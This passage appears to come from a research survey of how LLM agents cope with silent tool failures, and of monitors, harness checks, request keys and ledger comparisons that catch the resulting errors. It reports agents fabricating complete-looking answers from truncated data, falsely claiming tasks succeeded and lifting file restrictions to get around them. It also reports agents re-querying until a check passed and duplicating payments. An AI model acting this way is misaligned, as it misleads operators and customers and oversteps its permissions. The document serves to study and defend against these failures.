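| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one task, an agent had to add up revenue from a truncated result that contained only half of the rows. It reported a total of $32,000 "across all rows", when the correct total was $48,750. The agent's mistake was to claim that the rows were complete. "Fabricated" is a harsh word for this, because the agent added the numbers correctly and invented none of them.

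The 38.3% figure for truncated data may be too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. For example, a result with a single row could not be shortened. DeepSeek-V4 had the lowest overall fabrication rate, 5.5% of its runs, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest, 25.9%. But even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with truncated data.

Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion". The agent accepts faulty data as valid the first time it sees it, without retrying or flagging a problem, and builds its answer on it. When faults persisted on retry, agents that kept repeating a failing call fabricated less often, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that repeated failures lead agents to make something up. Agents that repeated the same visibly failing call at most once fabricated in 20.7% of runs. Those that repeated it three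 or more times fabricated in 7.0% and failed honestly in 82.2%.

These retry counts are weaker evidence than they seem. A truncated result is returned as a success and isn't counted as a failing call, so every run with truncated data falls into the low-retry group. That alone would raise the group's fabrication rate. When access was denied, fabrication stayed between 11 and 15% regardless of how often the agent retried.

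The researchers therefore also counted how often agents repeated the faulty call itself in runs with truncated or malformed data. In 554 of 609 runs (91%), the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The small number of repeats fits silent ingestion, but an agent that distrusted the result could also have switched to another tool without repeating the call.

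The best evidence comes from an experiment that kept the tasks and the point of failure the same and changed only what the faulty call returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result and 16.0% when they received an explicit denial. The difference between partial data and a denial was large for DeepSeek-V4 (25% and 0%) but small for Llama 3.1 8B (37% and 33%).

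Denied access led mostly to honest failure, partly because the researchers had stopped agents from changing file permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The grading counts this as recovery, but in a real system someone may have restricted the file on purpose. In that case, an agent that lifts the restriction has taken a harmful action, even though its answer is correct.

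### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch what the agents missed. Their monitor uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than any of the four agents. Once an error appears in the trace, the monitor reviews the run after every step, using counts of identical retries and consecutive errors. Up to five times per run, it can add an instruction to the agent's next turn, such as to stop retrying a call that will never work.

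The monitor also checks the final answer. In an early version, a language model simply judged whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The researchers' explanation is that the model was judging correctness without any means of verifying it. In the final version, ordinary code does most of the checking:

1. The code extracts the main values from the answer. If there are none to check, it asks the agent to restate its result.
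2. If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects the answer if the two differ.
3. The code rejects an answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output. The recalculation comes first because a correct total often appears in no tool output.
4. A language model checks the remaining answers, but only for whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

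A rejected answer goes back to the agent, which can revise it once or submit it again, so a correct answer that was wrongly rejected can still get through. With this monitor, the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the fourth check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. The two Llama agents gained most, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less but also gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers. The monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run, compared with 11 steps by the agent, so it adds considerably to the cost.

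The monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It starts work after an error, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs assigned this fault. The checks on the answer would not have caught the revenue mistake either, because 32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received. To catch it, the code would need an expected row count from a source other than the truncated result.

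### Whether prompts and reasoning help

Kraishan tested a simpler remedy, a line in the prompt asking the agent to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what it expected. This made no measurable difference to the detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered only the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so it is weak evidence about other models or other wording.

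Kaynar and colleagues tested telling agents to report missing data and never fabricate a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, with most of the drop on faults that returned an explicit error. With truncated data, the rate stayed about the same (38% before and 40% after). An agent can't follow the instruction if it doesn't detect that data is missing.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a more detailed prompt worked better in a test called ToolMaze. The prompt included a warning that tools might fail and instructions to check that fields were present and values reasonable, and to stop if the agent could not complete a step. ToolMaze has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools, with faults that are explicit or silent, and temporary or permanent. The silent faults include physically impossible values, missing fields and results that contradict themselves.

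With temporary silent faults, this prompt raised task success for Gemini 3.1 Pro from 6.75% to 43.25%, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 5.75% to 27.75%. MiniMax-M2.7 didn't improve (9.50% and 9.25%). Even with the prompt, the nine models recovered from silent faults about 37 percentage points less often than from explicit ones. The prompt may have worked better than Kraishan's because it was more specific, or because an impossible value is easier to spot than a number that is 30% too high.

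ToolMaze's absolute success rates may be too low for a reason unrelated to the injected faults. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports a bug in ToolMaze's harness. When a model requested several tool calls in one reply, the harness ran only the first but stored the whole reply, so the history made it look to the model as if every call had run.

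The evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. In Kraishan's matched pairs, the reasoning models treated the result of a faulty call as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often than the non-reasoning models, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery was about the same. The difference in noticing was clearest for Qwen3 and was not statistically significant for DeepSeek, whose reasoning model sometimes wrote tool calls as ordinary text that the harness never ran.

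When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% with truncated data. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Kraishan's result, which compares different models or settings rather than the same agents with and without written reasoning. Kraishan's measure also depends on what the agent writes, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counts as having missed it. Paying for a reasoning model may not improve detection, but operators have little reason to suppress an agent's reasoning to save money.

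### Results on newer models

Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Llama 3.1 models are small or old by current standards, so stronger models might have solved the problem. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. They took 167 points from nine e-commerce workflows already in use and gave every model the same recorded history up to each point. The last value in that history was correct, wrong with no error, or replaced by an explicit failure. In all three cases, the model could call the original tool again and get the correct value.

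The models detected between 21% and 34% of the silent errors. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but its task success fell from 76.5% with the correct value to 40.3% with the wrong one. GPT-5.5's fell from 71.6% to 36.3%. These detection rates are not directly comparable with Kraishan's 58.8%, because Zhang and colleagues required the model to both identify the problem and act on it. The wrong value was also part of a history the models had not produced, which may have made them less likely to flag it.

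Models detected about a third of the wrong numbers but only 10 to 12% of the wrong categories. For example, a profile tool might return "blockchain" as the main interest of someone who mostly watches local football. The word is a plausible interest, so the model has to compare it with other information about the person to detect the error. The stranger's order in run E is the same kind of error.

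Sometimes the result itself contains evidence that the data is wrong. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents, and in one scenario they had to find India's current population using a tool that returned figures from the 2011 census. The result included the year, but three of the agents presented the old figure as current. All five agents did worst on silent data faults of this kind.

Models often failed a task even after noticing an error. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model noticed an error, it succeeded in 65.5% of the runs where it called the original tool again and 38.7% of the runs where it did not. When they told three models to question every result before using it, all three noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed no more tasks than before.

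*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested a warning from outside the agent, which helped more. Four models from the DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 families attempted 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults and completed 10.9% on their own. The researchers then added code that compared each result with patterns from earlier fault-free runs, such as a price always being positive. When a result broke a pattern, the code attached a warning and a list of other tools the agent could use, and completion rose to 28.1%. In a separate test, the warning had no measurable effect without the list.

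The code could only detect the kinds of fault its patterns covered. When Panthi and Abdelfattah injected faults modelled on the incidents in Wu's personal-assistant system, the code detected about 46% of those outside its patterns, and the agents completed no more tasks than without it.

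## Testing results and effects against the outside system

Panthi and Abdelfattah's code compared each result with earlier ones, so it could catch a negative price but not an ordinary number that was the answer to a different question. In run B, 120 euros was a normal refundable amount for an order, so this comparison would have missed the fault. The harness can find such faults by sending the service more queries and checking whether the answers are consistent with each other.

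### APIs that ignore part of a request

An API (application programming interface) is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi looked for APIs that behave like the payment service in run B. They queried 15 public research APIs, including ones for databases of genes, chemicals and scientific papers. For each API, they compared the count without a filter, the count with the documented filter, and the counts with two or three plausible but wrong filter names.

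Ten of the 15 APIs responded to at least one wrong filter name with status 200 and the same record count as an unfiltered query. ChEMBL, a database of molecules, returned 2,921,148 records instead of 4,225, about 691 times the correct number. The wildlife database iNaturalist returned 18,185 instead of 11,212, an error that is much harder to spot. Three APIs ignored a valid filter when its value contained a typo. Of the 14 APIs that the researchers could test for page limits, six returned fewer records than requested without reporting an error. In total, 11 of the 15 had at least one of these silent faults.

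Commercial services can do the same. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a people-search API that returned 160,884 records for each of two differently malformed filters, which suggests it had discarded both. When the caller used "vice_president", a job title outside the API's vocabulary, it returned zero records and no error. An agent could easily report that zero as a real result.

The survey doesn't show how often agents trigger these faults, because the researchers chose the mistakes. On nine of the APIs, unguarded agents answered 92.1% of counting questions correctly when the documentation was correct and 3.5% when it had one wrong filter name.

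### Counts that have to add up

Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a set of checks in the harness that tests each result against invariants. Its main check is for counts. Suppose a catalogue contains 120 human tissue samples, of which 30 are liver and 90 are not, and an agent asks how many are human and liver. The harness then sends two queries of its own:

| Query | Correct API | API that ignores the tissue filter |
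|---|---|---|
| Human and liver (the agent's query) | 30 | 120 |
| Human and not liver | 90 | 120 |
| Human | 120 | 120 |
| Sum of the first two rows | 120, as it should be | 240 instead of 120 |

If an API applies its filters correctly, then N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A), where N(A) is the count it returns for query A. A mismatch shows that the API did not answer at least one of the queries as sent.

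The harness repeats the test for every condition in the query, because testing one condition can miss a fault in another. Suppose the catalogue also has 80 animal samples, 20 of them liver, and the API ignores the species filter instead. It returns 50 for human liver samples, 150 for other human samples and 200 for all human samples, so the first two counts correctly add up to the third. Testing the species condition exposes the fault, because the API returns 50 for human liver samples and 50 for non-human liver samples, which add up to 100, but only 50 for all liver samples.

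SilentGuard also has simpler checks. It can reject a request that contains a parameter that isn't in the API's published list, or change a filter's value and see whether the result changes. If the result is a list, it can check that every record meets the filter and that none appears twice.

In run B, the parameter check would have been enough if the payment service published a list of its fields, because "item" would not be on it. Without such a list, the harness could query the refundable amount of each item and compare the sum with the order total. For a 120-euro order of three items, the service would return 120 euros for each, or 360 euros in total. The comparison would have to account for delivery charges and discounts, or it would also reject correct results.

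Not every request allows such a test. Dip and colleagues classified 84 documented operations in 13 public APIs and found that 61 allow an exact check. These include all the searches and lists, but only 5 of the 16 lookups by identifier. A lookup by identifier, such as fetching an order by its number, may have no second query to compare it with.

### Warning the agent or withholding the value

When a result fails a check, SilentGuard repeats the agent's request once in case the fault was temporary. If the new result also fails, the harness can warn the agent or withhold the value. Dip and colleagues compared these options on 36 counting questions about a synthetic catalogue of 400 records. They injected six types of fault, each of which returned status 200 and recurred on every call. Seven open-weight models answered each question twice under each fault.

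| What the harness did | Wrong answers with a fault | Range across models | Correct answers without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 32 to 87% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 19 to 87% | 86.3% |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0 to 59% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value | 1.7% | 0 to 3.7% | 84.9% |

Many agents noticed the warning and still reported the number. Their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Explicitly allowing agents to give no number helped a great deal, though the effect varied by model. When the prompt gave this permission without any evidence of a fault, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

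The extra queries greatly reduced wrong answers only when the harness blocked the results that an LLM judge suspected. When the judge saw only the request and the response, 71.7% of answers were still wrong if it advised the agent, and 70.8% if the harness blocked every result it suspected. When the judge also saw the results of the extra queries, 71.2% were still wrong if it gave advice, which the agent was free to ignore, but only 6.1% if the harness blocked results based on its verdict.

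When SilentGuard withholds a count, it removes the number from the result and tells the agent why. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check as the final answer. If the agent submits any other count, the harness rejects it up to twice and then answers that the count cannot be determined. Leaving the failed number visible raised the share of wrong answers to 8.8%, partly because agents kept changing the query until one passed and then reported its count.

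Three GPT-5.6 models also gave wrong answers in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulted runs without a guard, and in at most 1.4% with SilentGuard. With a warning, GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers fell from 89.4% to 11.3%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. When the researchers told the three models to run the check themselves, wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but correct answers on fault-free tasks also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%. These runs took place on the internal platform of the biotechnology company Genentech, which doesn't release the logs, so outsiders can't recheck the results.

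### What withholding costs

SilentGuard achieved its low error rate almost entirely by not giving a number. In runs with a fault, it answered "cannot be determined" 95.8% of the time, and correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Some of the correct answers were lost in runs where a fault made the API ignore the word "not". That fault breaks the harness's test query but can leave the agent's count correct.

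Dip and colleagues estimated SilentGuard's effect when a service is faulty a quarter of the time. Agents using it would answer 67% of questions and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while unguarded agents would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. The benefit shrinks as faults become rarer.

Agents recovered much more often when a different query could give the right answer. In the test on nine real APIs whose documentation gave a wrong filter name, SilentGuard raised correct answers from 3.5% to 69.5% and cut wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%. The parameter check alone did about as well (21.0% wrong), because it blocked the bad request and listed the allowed parameters for the agent. It needs no extra queries, so operators should start with it. But it can't detect a wrong value for a valid parameter. When the documentation gave the wrong date format, every answer was wrong with the parameter check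 alone. With the full system, only 20.0% were wrong, but just 2.9% were correct.

Some faults change the counts without changing their sum. If the API matches "liver" as a prefix and also counts ten samples labelled "liver-adjacent", it returns 40 for human liver samples and 80 for the rest. These still add up to 120, so the check passes. After finalising SilentGuard, Dip and colleagues wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all the remaining ones came from cases where the check had not fired. For faults that nobody had in mind when designing the checks, the 24.5% is a better guide than the 1.7%, though it isn't an estimate for real services, because the researchers chose the faults.

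The check can also give false alarms. If five of the 120 human samples have no tissue recorded, an API might leave them out of both filtered counts and return 30 and 85. Someone might also add a record between queries, which would change the total. The counts added up in all 25 queries the researchers tried on live services, but that is a small test.

The count check needs two extra queries per condition. The average faulted run took 18.9 seconds instead of 9.2 and used 9,055 tokens instead of 3,183, although the harness made no extra model calls. Stopping at the first failed condition would reduce the queries for faulty results, but not for correct ones, which have to pass every test.

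Dip and colleagues also tried having the harness repair the answer by calculating the count another way. With this repair, 57.3% of answers were correct on the original faults. On the new faults, the harness released 49 wrong counts marked as verified, which a user could not have told from correct ones.

### Warnings that offer another tool

Outcome Monitors, a system by Panthi and Abdelfattah, learns patterns in tool results and warns the agent when a result breaks one. It can learn that prices are always positive, or that the flight number in a result always matches the one requested. The agent receives the whole result with the warning and a list of other tools, and decides what to do. Learning the patterns takes under two seconds and requires no model calls.

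In the ToolMaze tests, agents switched to a listed tool after 48.6% of warnings. They called some other tool after 33.5% and repeated the original call after 14.0%.

The warnings helped most when the fault would otherwise have stopped the agent from finishing. Panthi and Abdelfattah also used 50 customer-service tasks from the retail part of τ-bench, a benchmark with a simulated shop. Warnings raised completion by 14 percentage points for one DeepSeek model and 12 for another. When an order had an impossible status, the first model completed 20 of the 50 tasks with warnings and 6 without. When the payment total didn't match the item prices, it completed 35 either way. In AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, the model completed 25 of 32 tasks with or without warnings.

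Panthi and Abdelfattah argue that warnings should be non-binding, because a false alarm then only adds text and the agent can still take any action. That text can still do harm. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, only the warned agent completed five of the tasks with false alarms, and only the unwarned agent completed another five.

False alarms are a good reason not to block results that match these patterns. In an audit on difficult ToolMaze tasks, the code flagged 79.6% of faulty results and 1.39% of correct ones. If one result in 100 were faulty, blocking every flagged result would withhold about 138 correct results for every 80 faulty ones.

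Dip and colleagues conclude that only enforcement works reliably across models. When they ran Outcome Monitors on their counting questions, 72.2% of answers were still wrong. This is weak evidence against warnings, because the learned patterns flagged only 3.5% of the faulted runs, and blocking on the same patterns still left 70.9% of answers wrong. The result for the count check is stronger evidence, because that check did find the faults and 70.1% of answers were still wrong after its warning.

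Even so, adding a list of recovery tools to that warning reduced wrong answers to 37.2%, which fits Panthi and Abdelfattah's finding that the list produces the gain. The two papers also measured success differently. Agents in ToolMaze could often finish the task with another tool, while in the counting questions the fault persisted and the score depended on whether the agent reported a wrong number.

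In practice, the two designs are more similar than their conclusions suggest. SilentGuard also only warns when a result breaks a learned pattern, unless the pattern has held in at least 98 clean examples, and no pattern had. When Dip and colleagues withheld results that broke learned patterns in ToolMaze, agents completed 32.1% of tasks, compared with 33.5% when they only received warnings. An operator can likewise withhold a value when a broken invariant proves a fault, and warn when a broken pattern only suggests one. For the refund agent, item amounts that add up to more than the order total would justify withholding the figure. An unusually large refund would justify a warning, or a person's approval before payment.

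### Checking whether a write took effect

A write is a request that changes something, such as a refund. A refund request that times out may still have gone through, and a read-back, which queries the system afterward, can often show whether it did. Dip and colleagues list read-backs as an exact check for writes but did not test them.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) presents a wrapper that reads the record back after a write whose outcome is uncertain, and repeats the write only if the change is missing. The check has to compare every important field, because a record can exist with its amount missing. For a refund, it would compare the order, amount, recipient and status. The check can return "true", "false", or "unknown" when an update may not be visible yet.

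In one simulated task, the agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with a duplicate action from 72% to 20%. Each setting had only 25 runs, and the comparison agent was prompted to retry without checking. The wrapper would probably help less with an agent that already checks before retrying.

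Many current models check whether an action succeeded before retrying it. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment, over 25,930 runs. Code graded each run against a ledger of every action the services had carried out. When a write had succeeded but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the write in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. Two weaker models duplicated it in 18%.

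Li instructed the agents to carry out every action exactly once. In a test with six of the models, leaving out this instruction raised duplicates from 12% to 22% for faults where the agent could check whether the action had gone through by reading back the system's state.

Read-backs fail when the original request is still on its way. Suppose the agent sends a 40-euro refund at 12:00:00 and the call times out. At 12:00:30 the agent looks for the refund, finds nothing and sends it again. The first request then completes at 12:01:30, and the customer receives two refunds totalling 80 euros. In Li's tests with delays of this kind, the strongest models created a duplicate in 56% of runs.

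More careful checking can't solve this problem. Li proves this by comparing two cases: the first request never arrives, or it arrives after the agent has retried. Until the delayed request arrives, every read-back gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task in the first case must therefore pay twice in the second, unless it knows how long a request can stay in transit. When every delay was 90 seconds, an agent that waited two minutes before checking completed the task correctly and without duplicates in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the rate was only 84% even with an hour's wait.

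Some services also take time to show completed writes, so a read-back can wrongly suggest that a write failed. After a lost reply, agents that did a read-back before retrying created duplicates in 13.4% of runs with delayed reads, compared with 0.8% of runs with immediate reads. The strongest models created duplicates less often when a read-back couldn't check the write than when it could, because they asked a simulated human operator in 87% of runs. That operator always knew whether the write had succeeded, but a real employee might not.

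Telling a model about a safeguard can make it less careful. Li added code and told GPT-6 Sol that the code would check before any identical retry. When requests were delayed, the model asked the operator in 3% of runs instead of 12%, and its duplicate rate rose from 50% to 71%.

### Request keys

A request key, usually called an idempotency key, is an identifier that the caller sends with a write. The service performs the write for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. If both refund requests in the example had used the same key, the customer would have received 40 euros, whichever request arrived first.

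Li compared services that accepted keys on few writes with otherwise identical services that accepted them on every write that could create a duplicate. Across four models, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The agents attached a key in 98% of runs with a fault. Most of the remaining duplicates after delayed requests came from runs where the first attempt had no key. In two cases, the agent made a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, so the service could not match the retry to the first attempt.

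The harness should therefore create the key, store it with the customer's case and reuse it for every attempt. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues calculate their key from the agent's identifier, the type of action, its contents and a time period. This method has a weakness for refunds, because a retry in the next period or with a slightly different description would get a new key. A key based on the case number and the item would stay the same.

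Keys also make automatic retries safer. When most writes in Li's tests had no keys, automatically repeating failed requests reduced the share of runs completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%. If the payment service doesn't accept keys, the harness should repeat a refund only after an error that means the service did not process it, such as the 503 for an overloaded service. It should not repeat a refund after a timeout, because the service may have already processed it.

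Network software can also deliver one request twice. The agent then receives an ordinary success and has no reason to check. Without an idempotency key, nothing on the agent's side can prevent the duplicate, so the operator has to find it afterwards in the service's records.

### Comparing claims with the ledger

The operator can find duplicates by comparing what the agent claimed to have done with the payment service's ledger every day. The agent's report alone is little help. In 90% of the runs where Li's agents created a duplicate, they reported the task as completed.

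When a case closes, the harness should record each claim in a fixed form with the case number, request key, order, amount and the refund number from the service. A program then downloads the day's refunds and matches them to the cases by request key. It must check that every claimed refund has exactly one ledger entry and that every ledger entry belongs to a case. The second check finds refunds that the agent never reported.

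For the refund agent, a day's comparison might look like this:

| Run | Agent's claim | Payment service's ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 120 euros | 120 euros | Match, unless the program also checks the kettle's price |
| C | 40 euros | No entry | Missing refund |
| D | 40 euros | 40 euros | Match, because the ledger doesn't show the skipped identity check |
| E | 40 euros | 40 euros on a stranger's order | Match, if the order number comes from the agent |
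| Retry after a timeout, without a key | 40 euros | Two entries of 40 euros | Duplicate refund |

This catches run C on the same day, without anyone reading the conversation or waiting for the customer to complain. For run B, the program needs the price from the shop's order database, because the agent's claim and the ledger contain the same mistake.

Delayed updates can cause false alarms. A refund made at 23:58 may not appear in the ledger until the next day. The program should mark such a case as pending and alert someone only if the refund is still missing after the service's usual delay. It should never send a new refund by itself, because a false alarm would then cause a double payment. Refunds that employees make by hand, as in run A, also need a case number, or they will appear in the ledger as unexplained payments.

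Run E is the hardest to catch because the payment is valid. A read-back would confirm that the service paid 40 euros on the order the agent named, and a request key would only ensure that the stranger was paid once. To find the mistake, the program must get the customer's identity from a source the agent did not choose, such as the account she was logged in to when she wrote. If she wrote from an unknown email address, there may be no such source.

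A copy of an email in the "sent" folder shows that the agent sent it, but not that its contents were true or that it went to the right person. The operator also can't take the email back. In Li's tests, agents were no more careful with irreversible actions such as emails than with reversible ones. In runs with an uncertain result, they repeated irreversible actions without checking 9.6% of the time and reversible actions 6.3% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

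## False reports of success, and successes that broke the rules

Many operators can check an agent's claims about payments against a ledger, but they have no ledger for its other work, such as changing bookings or explaining a policy. For that work, they often rely on two simpler signals: the agent's own report that it has finished, and code that checks whether the outside system's end state is correct, but not how the agent reached it.

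The first signal fails to catch the false success in run C, where the agent never made the refund. In run D, the agent made the correct refund but skipped the identity check, and the second signal fails to catch this corrupt success.

### How often agents falsely report success

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, counted false successes in 9,876 published runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In each run, a language model plays a customer of an airline, shop or phone company, and code scores the run as a success if the database ends in the expected state. The agents came from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

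Advani classified the 1,730 failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "has been processed", and as an honest failure if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot". Runs whose last message had both kinds of phrase, or neither, counted as ambiguous.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes among failures | False successes among all runs |
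|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 48% | about 11% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |

Agents falsely reported success in 616 runs (6%). If they also reported success in every run that succeeded, about 7% of their success reports were false.

The telecom figure may be low because the simulated customer there can check independently whether the problem is solved. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, since the benchmark has one such domain, with 15 false successes. If the hypothesis is right, false successes should be more common among refund agents, because a customer may have to wait days to see whether the money arrives.

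The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but in its false successes it used that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

Advani also studied 1,879 failed runs from AppWorld, by agents built on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. These agents write "success" or "fail" to a database when they finish, so nobody has to interpret their wording. The agent wrote "success" in 75.8% of the failed runs. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs, because the other two never reported failure. Agents of the two designs included wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71%) were false. An operator therefore can't assume that the 7% from the customer-service runs applies to a different agent.

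Nobody checked whether the agents had done what they claimed, so the customer-service labels also cover runs in which an agent truthfully reported doing the wrong thing, such as the 120-euro refund in run B. The labels can also miss false reports of success. If the agent in run C wrote only "your refund is on its way", none of Advani's phrases would match and the run would count as ambiguous. The 361 ambiguous failures may include runs like this.

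### What LLM judges made of these runs

An operator could have a second model read each trace and decide whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five LLM judges on a balanced sample of about 300 customer-service runs and measured their AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.

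The highest score for any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's last message from the trace. With the message included, it scored 0.58. Telling it to work through a checklist made no difference, and telling it to review the run turn by turn raised the score only to 0.59. It scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, which included the actions the agent should have taken.

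Advani's explanation is that the judges took confident closing language as evidence of completion. Four of the five judges did better without the last message, which supports this. Advani also treats it as a mistake that the judges considered runs with an honest admission of failure much more likely to have failed than runs with a confident message. This is weaker evidence, because an agent that admits failure usually has failed, so a sensible judge would also be more certain that those runs failed.

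Some false successes are also hard to recognise from the trace. If the agent cancels the wrong booking and the airline's system confirms it, the trace contains a valid call, a success response and an accurate message. A judge would have to work out from the conversation that the customer meant a different booking.

On the app runs, the best judge scored only 0.54, but this result can't show that the judges failed. Advani gave them 100 false successes and 100 honest failures and asked whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was always "no". A judge that answered "no" with the same confidence each time would have been right on all 200 runs and still scored 0.5.

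### A classifier that counts words

Advani also trained simple text classifiers that count words and word pairs and learn from labelled runs which ones indicate a false success. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on customer-service tasks that were not in the training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better. The simple classifiers take about a millisecond per run, while a judge takes about four seconds.

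Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs and about 70 are false successes, roughly the rate in Advani's test. If an employee reviews the 100 runs that the classifier rates as most suspicious, about 50 will be false successes (50% precision and 72% recall), and about 20 others will remain undiscovered. The best judge found only 13% of the false successes when it flagged the same share of runs.

The gap between 72% and 13% exaggerates the classifier's advantage over the judge. The reported precision and recall imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's. At 45%, a judge that flags only 10% of runs can find at most 22% of the false successes, even if every flag is correct. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, and by that measure the classifier still does clearly better (0.83 against 0.64).

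But part of this advantage comes from how Advani labelled the runs. A failed run counted as a false success only if the last message contained a completion phrase and no admission of failure. Real successes didn't have to meet this condition, and in some the right outcome was to refuse the request. A classifier can therefore do fairly well by recognising completion phrases, and the two most useful features were "has been" and "successfully".

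Advani checked for this problem in two ways. Removing the 30 most useful features lowered AUROC by only 0.001, and hiding the last message lowered it by about 0.01. Neither check rules the problem out, because the first, and apparently the second, used the same tasks for training and testing, so the classifier could also have learned which tasks agents tend to fail.

The classifier also transfers poorly. When Advani trained it on airline runs and tested it on retail runs, or the reverse, AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the simplest classifier to between 0.79 and 0.83. To get those examples, a shop would first have to find at least 50 false successes another way, such as by comparing claims with the ledger.

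For the app runs, Advani reports an AUROC of 0.95 for a classifier that reads the sequence of API calls. All 1,879 of those runs had failed, so the classifier appears to separate agents that claimed success from agents that admitted failure, which an operator can already read from the status field. The operator needs to know which "success" reports are true, and the AUROC doesn't measure that.

Advani recommends the classifier only for choosing which runs a person should review. For high-stakes uses, Advani calls for checking directly whether the agent's actions agree with the state of the outside system.

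### Judges with better evidence

The judges Advani tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer among the strongest models, and current models may do better. But what a judge is given to read and told to check can matter more than how strong it is.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk that issues refunds under a written procedure. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 copies of them, each with one injected fault. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's reply to the customer was identical to the reply in the correct run. One of these faults, a refund issued without the required eligibility check, closely resembles run D.

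The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. When it saw only the request and the reply, it flagged 33% of the correct runs and flagged the 200 faulty runs exactly as often as their correct counterparts. When it saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faulty runs and none of the 100 correct ones.

The same judge was poor at checking the agent's promises. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to otherwise correct replies. The judge caught one of the four every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. This matters for run C, where the fault is also an unsupported statement in the reply.

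Mohammadi's runs were much easier to judge than Advani's. Each run followed a six-step script and contained at most one fault, and the judge had the written procedure to compare it with. An even smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, flagged every correct run as faulty. Mohammadi's result shows that a judge can find skipped steps in short runs with clear rules, but not how well the same method works on long conversations.

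Judges also make mistakes on facts that the trace settles. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, with a rule checker written in ordinary code on 159 actions by customer-service agents. The two disagreed on 77. The transcripts showed that the judge was wrong in 30 of these cases, including four in which it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier was too old for a 24-hour cancellation window. The code was wrong in 3, and almost all the other disagreements were over how to interpret a rule.

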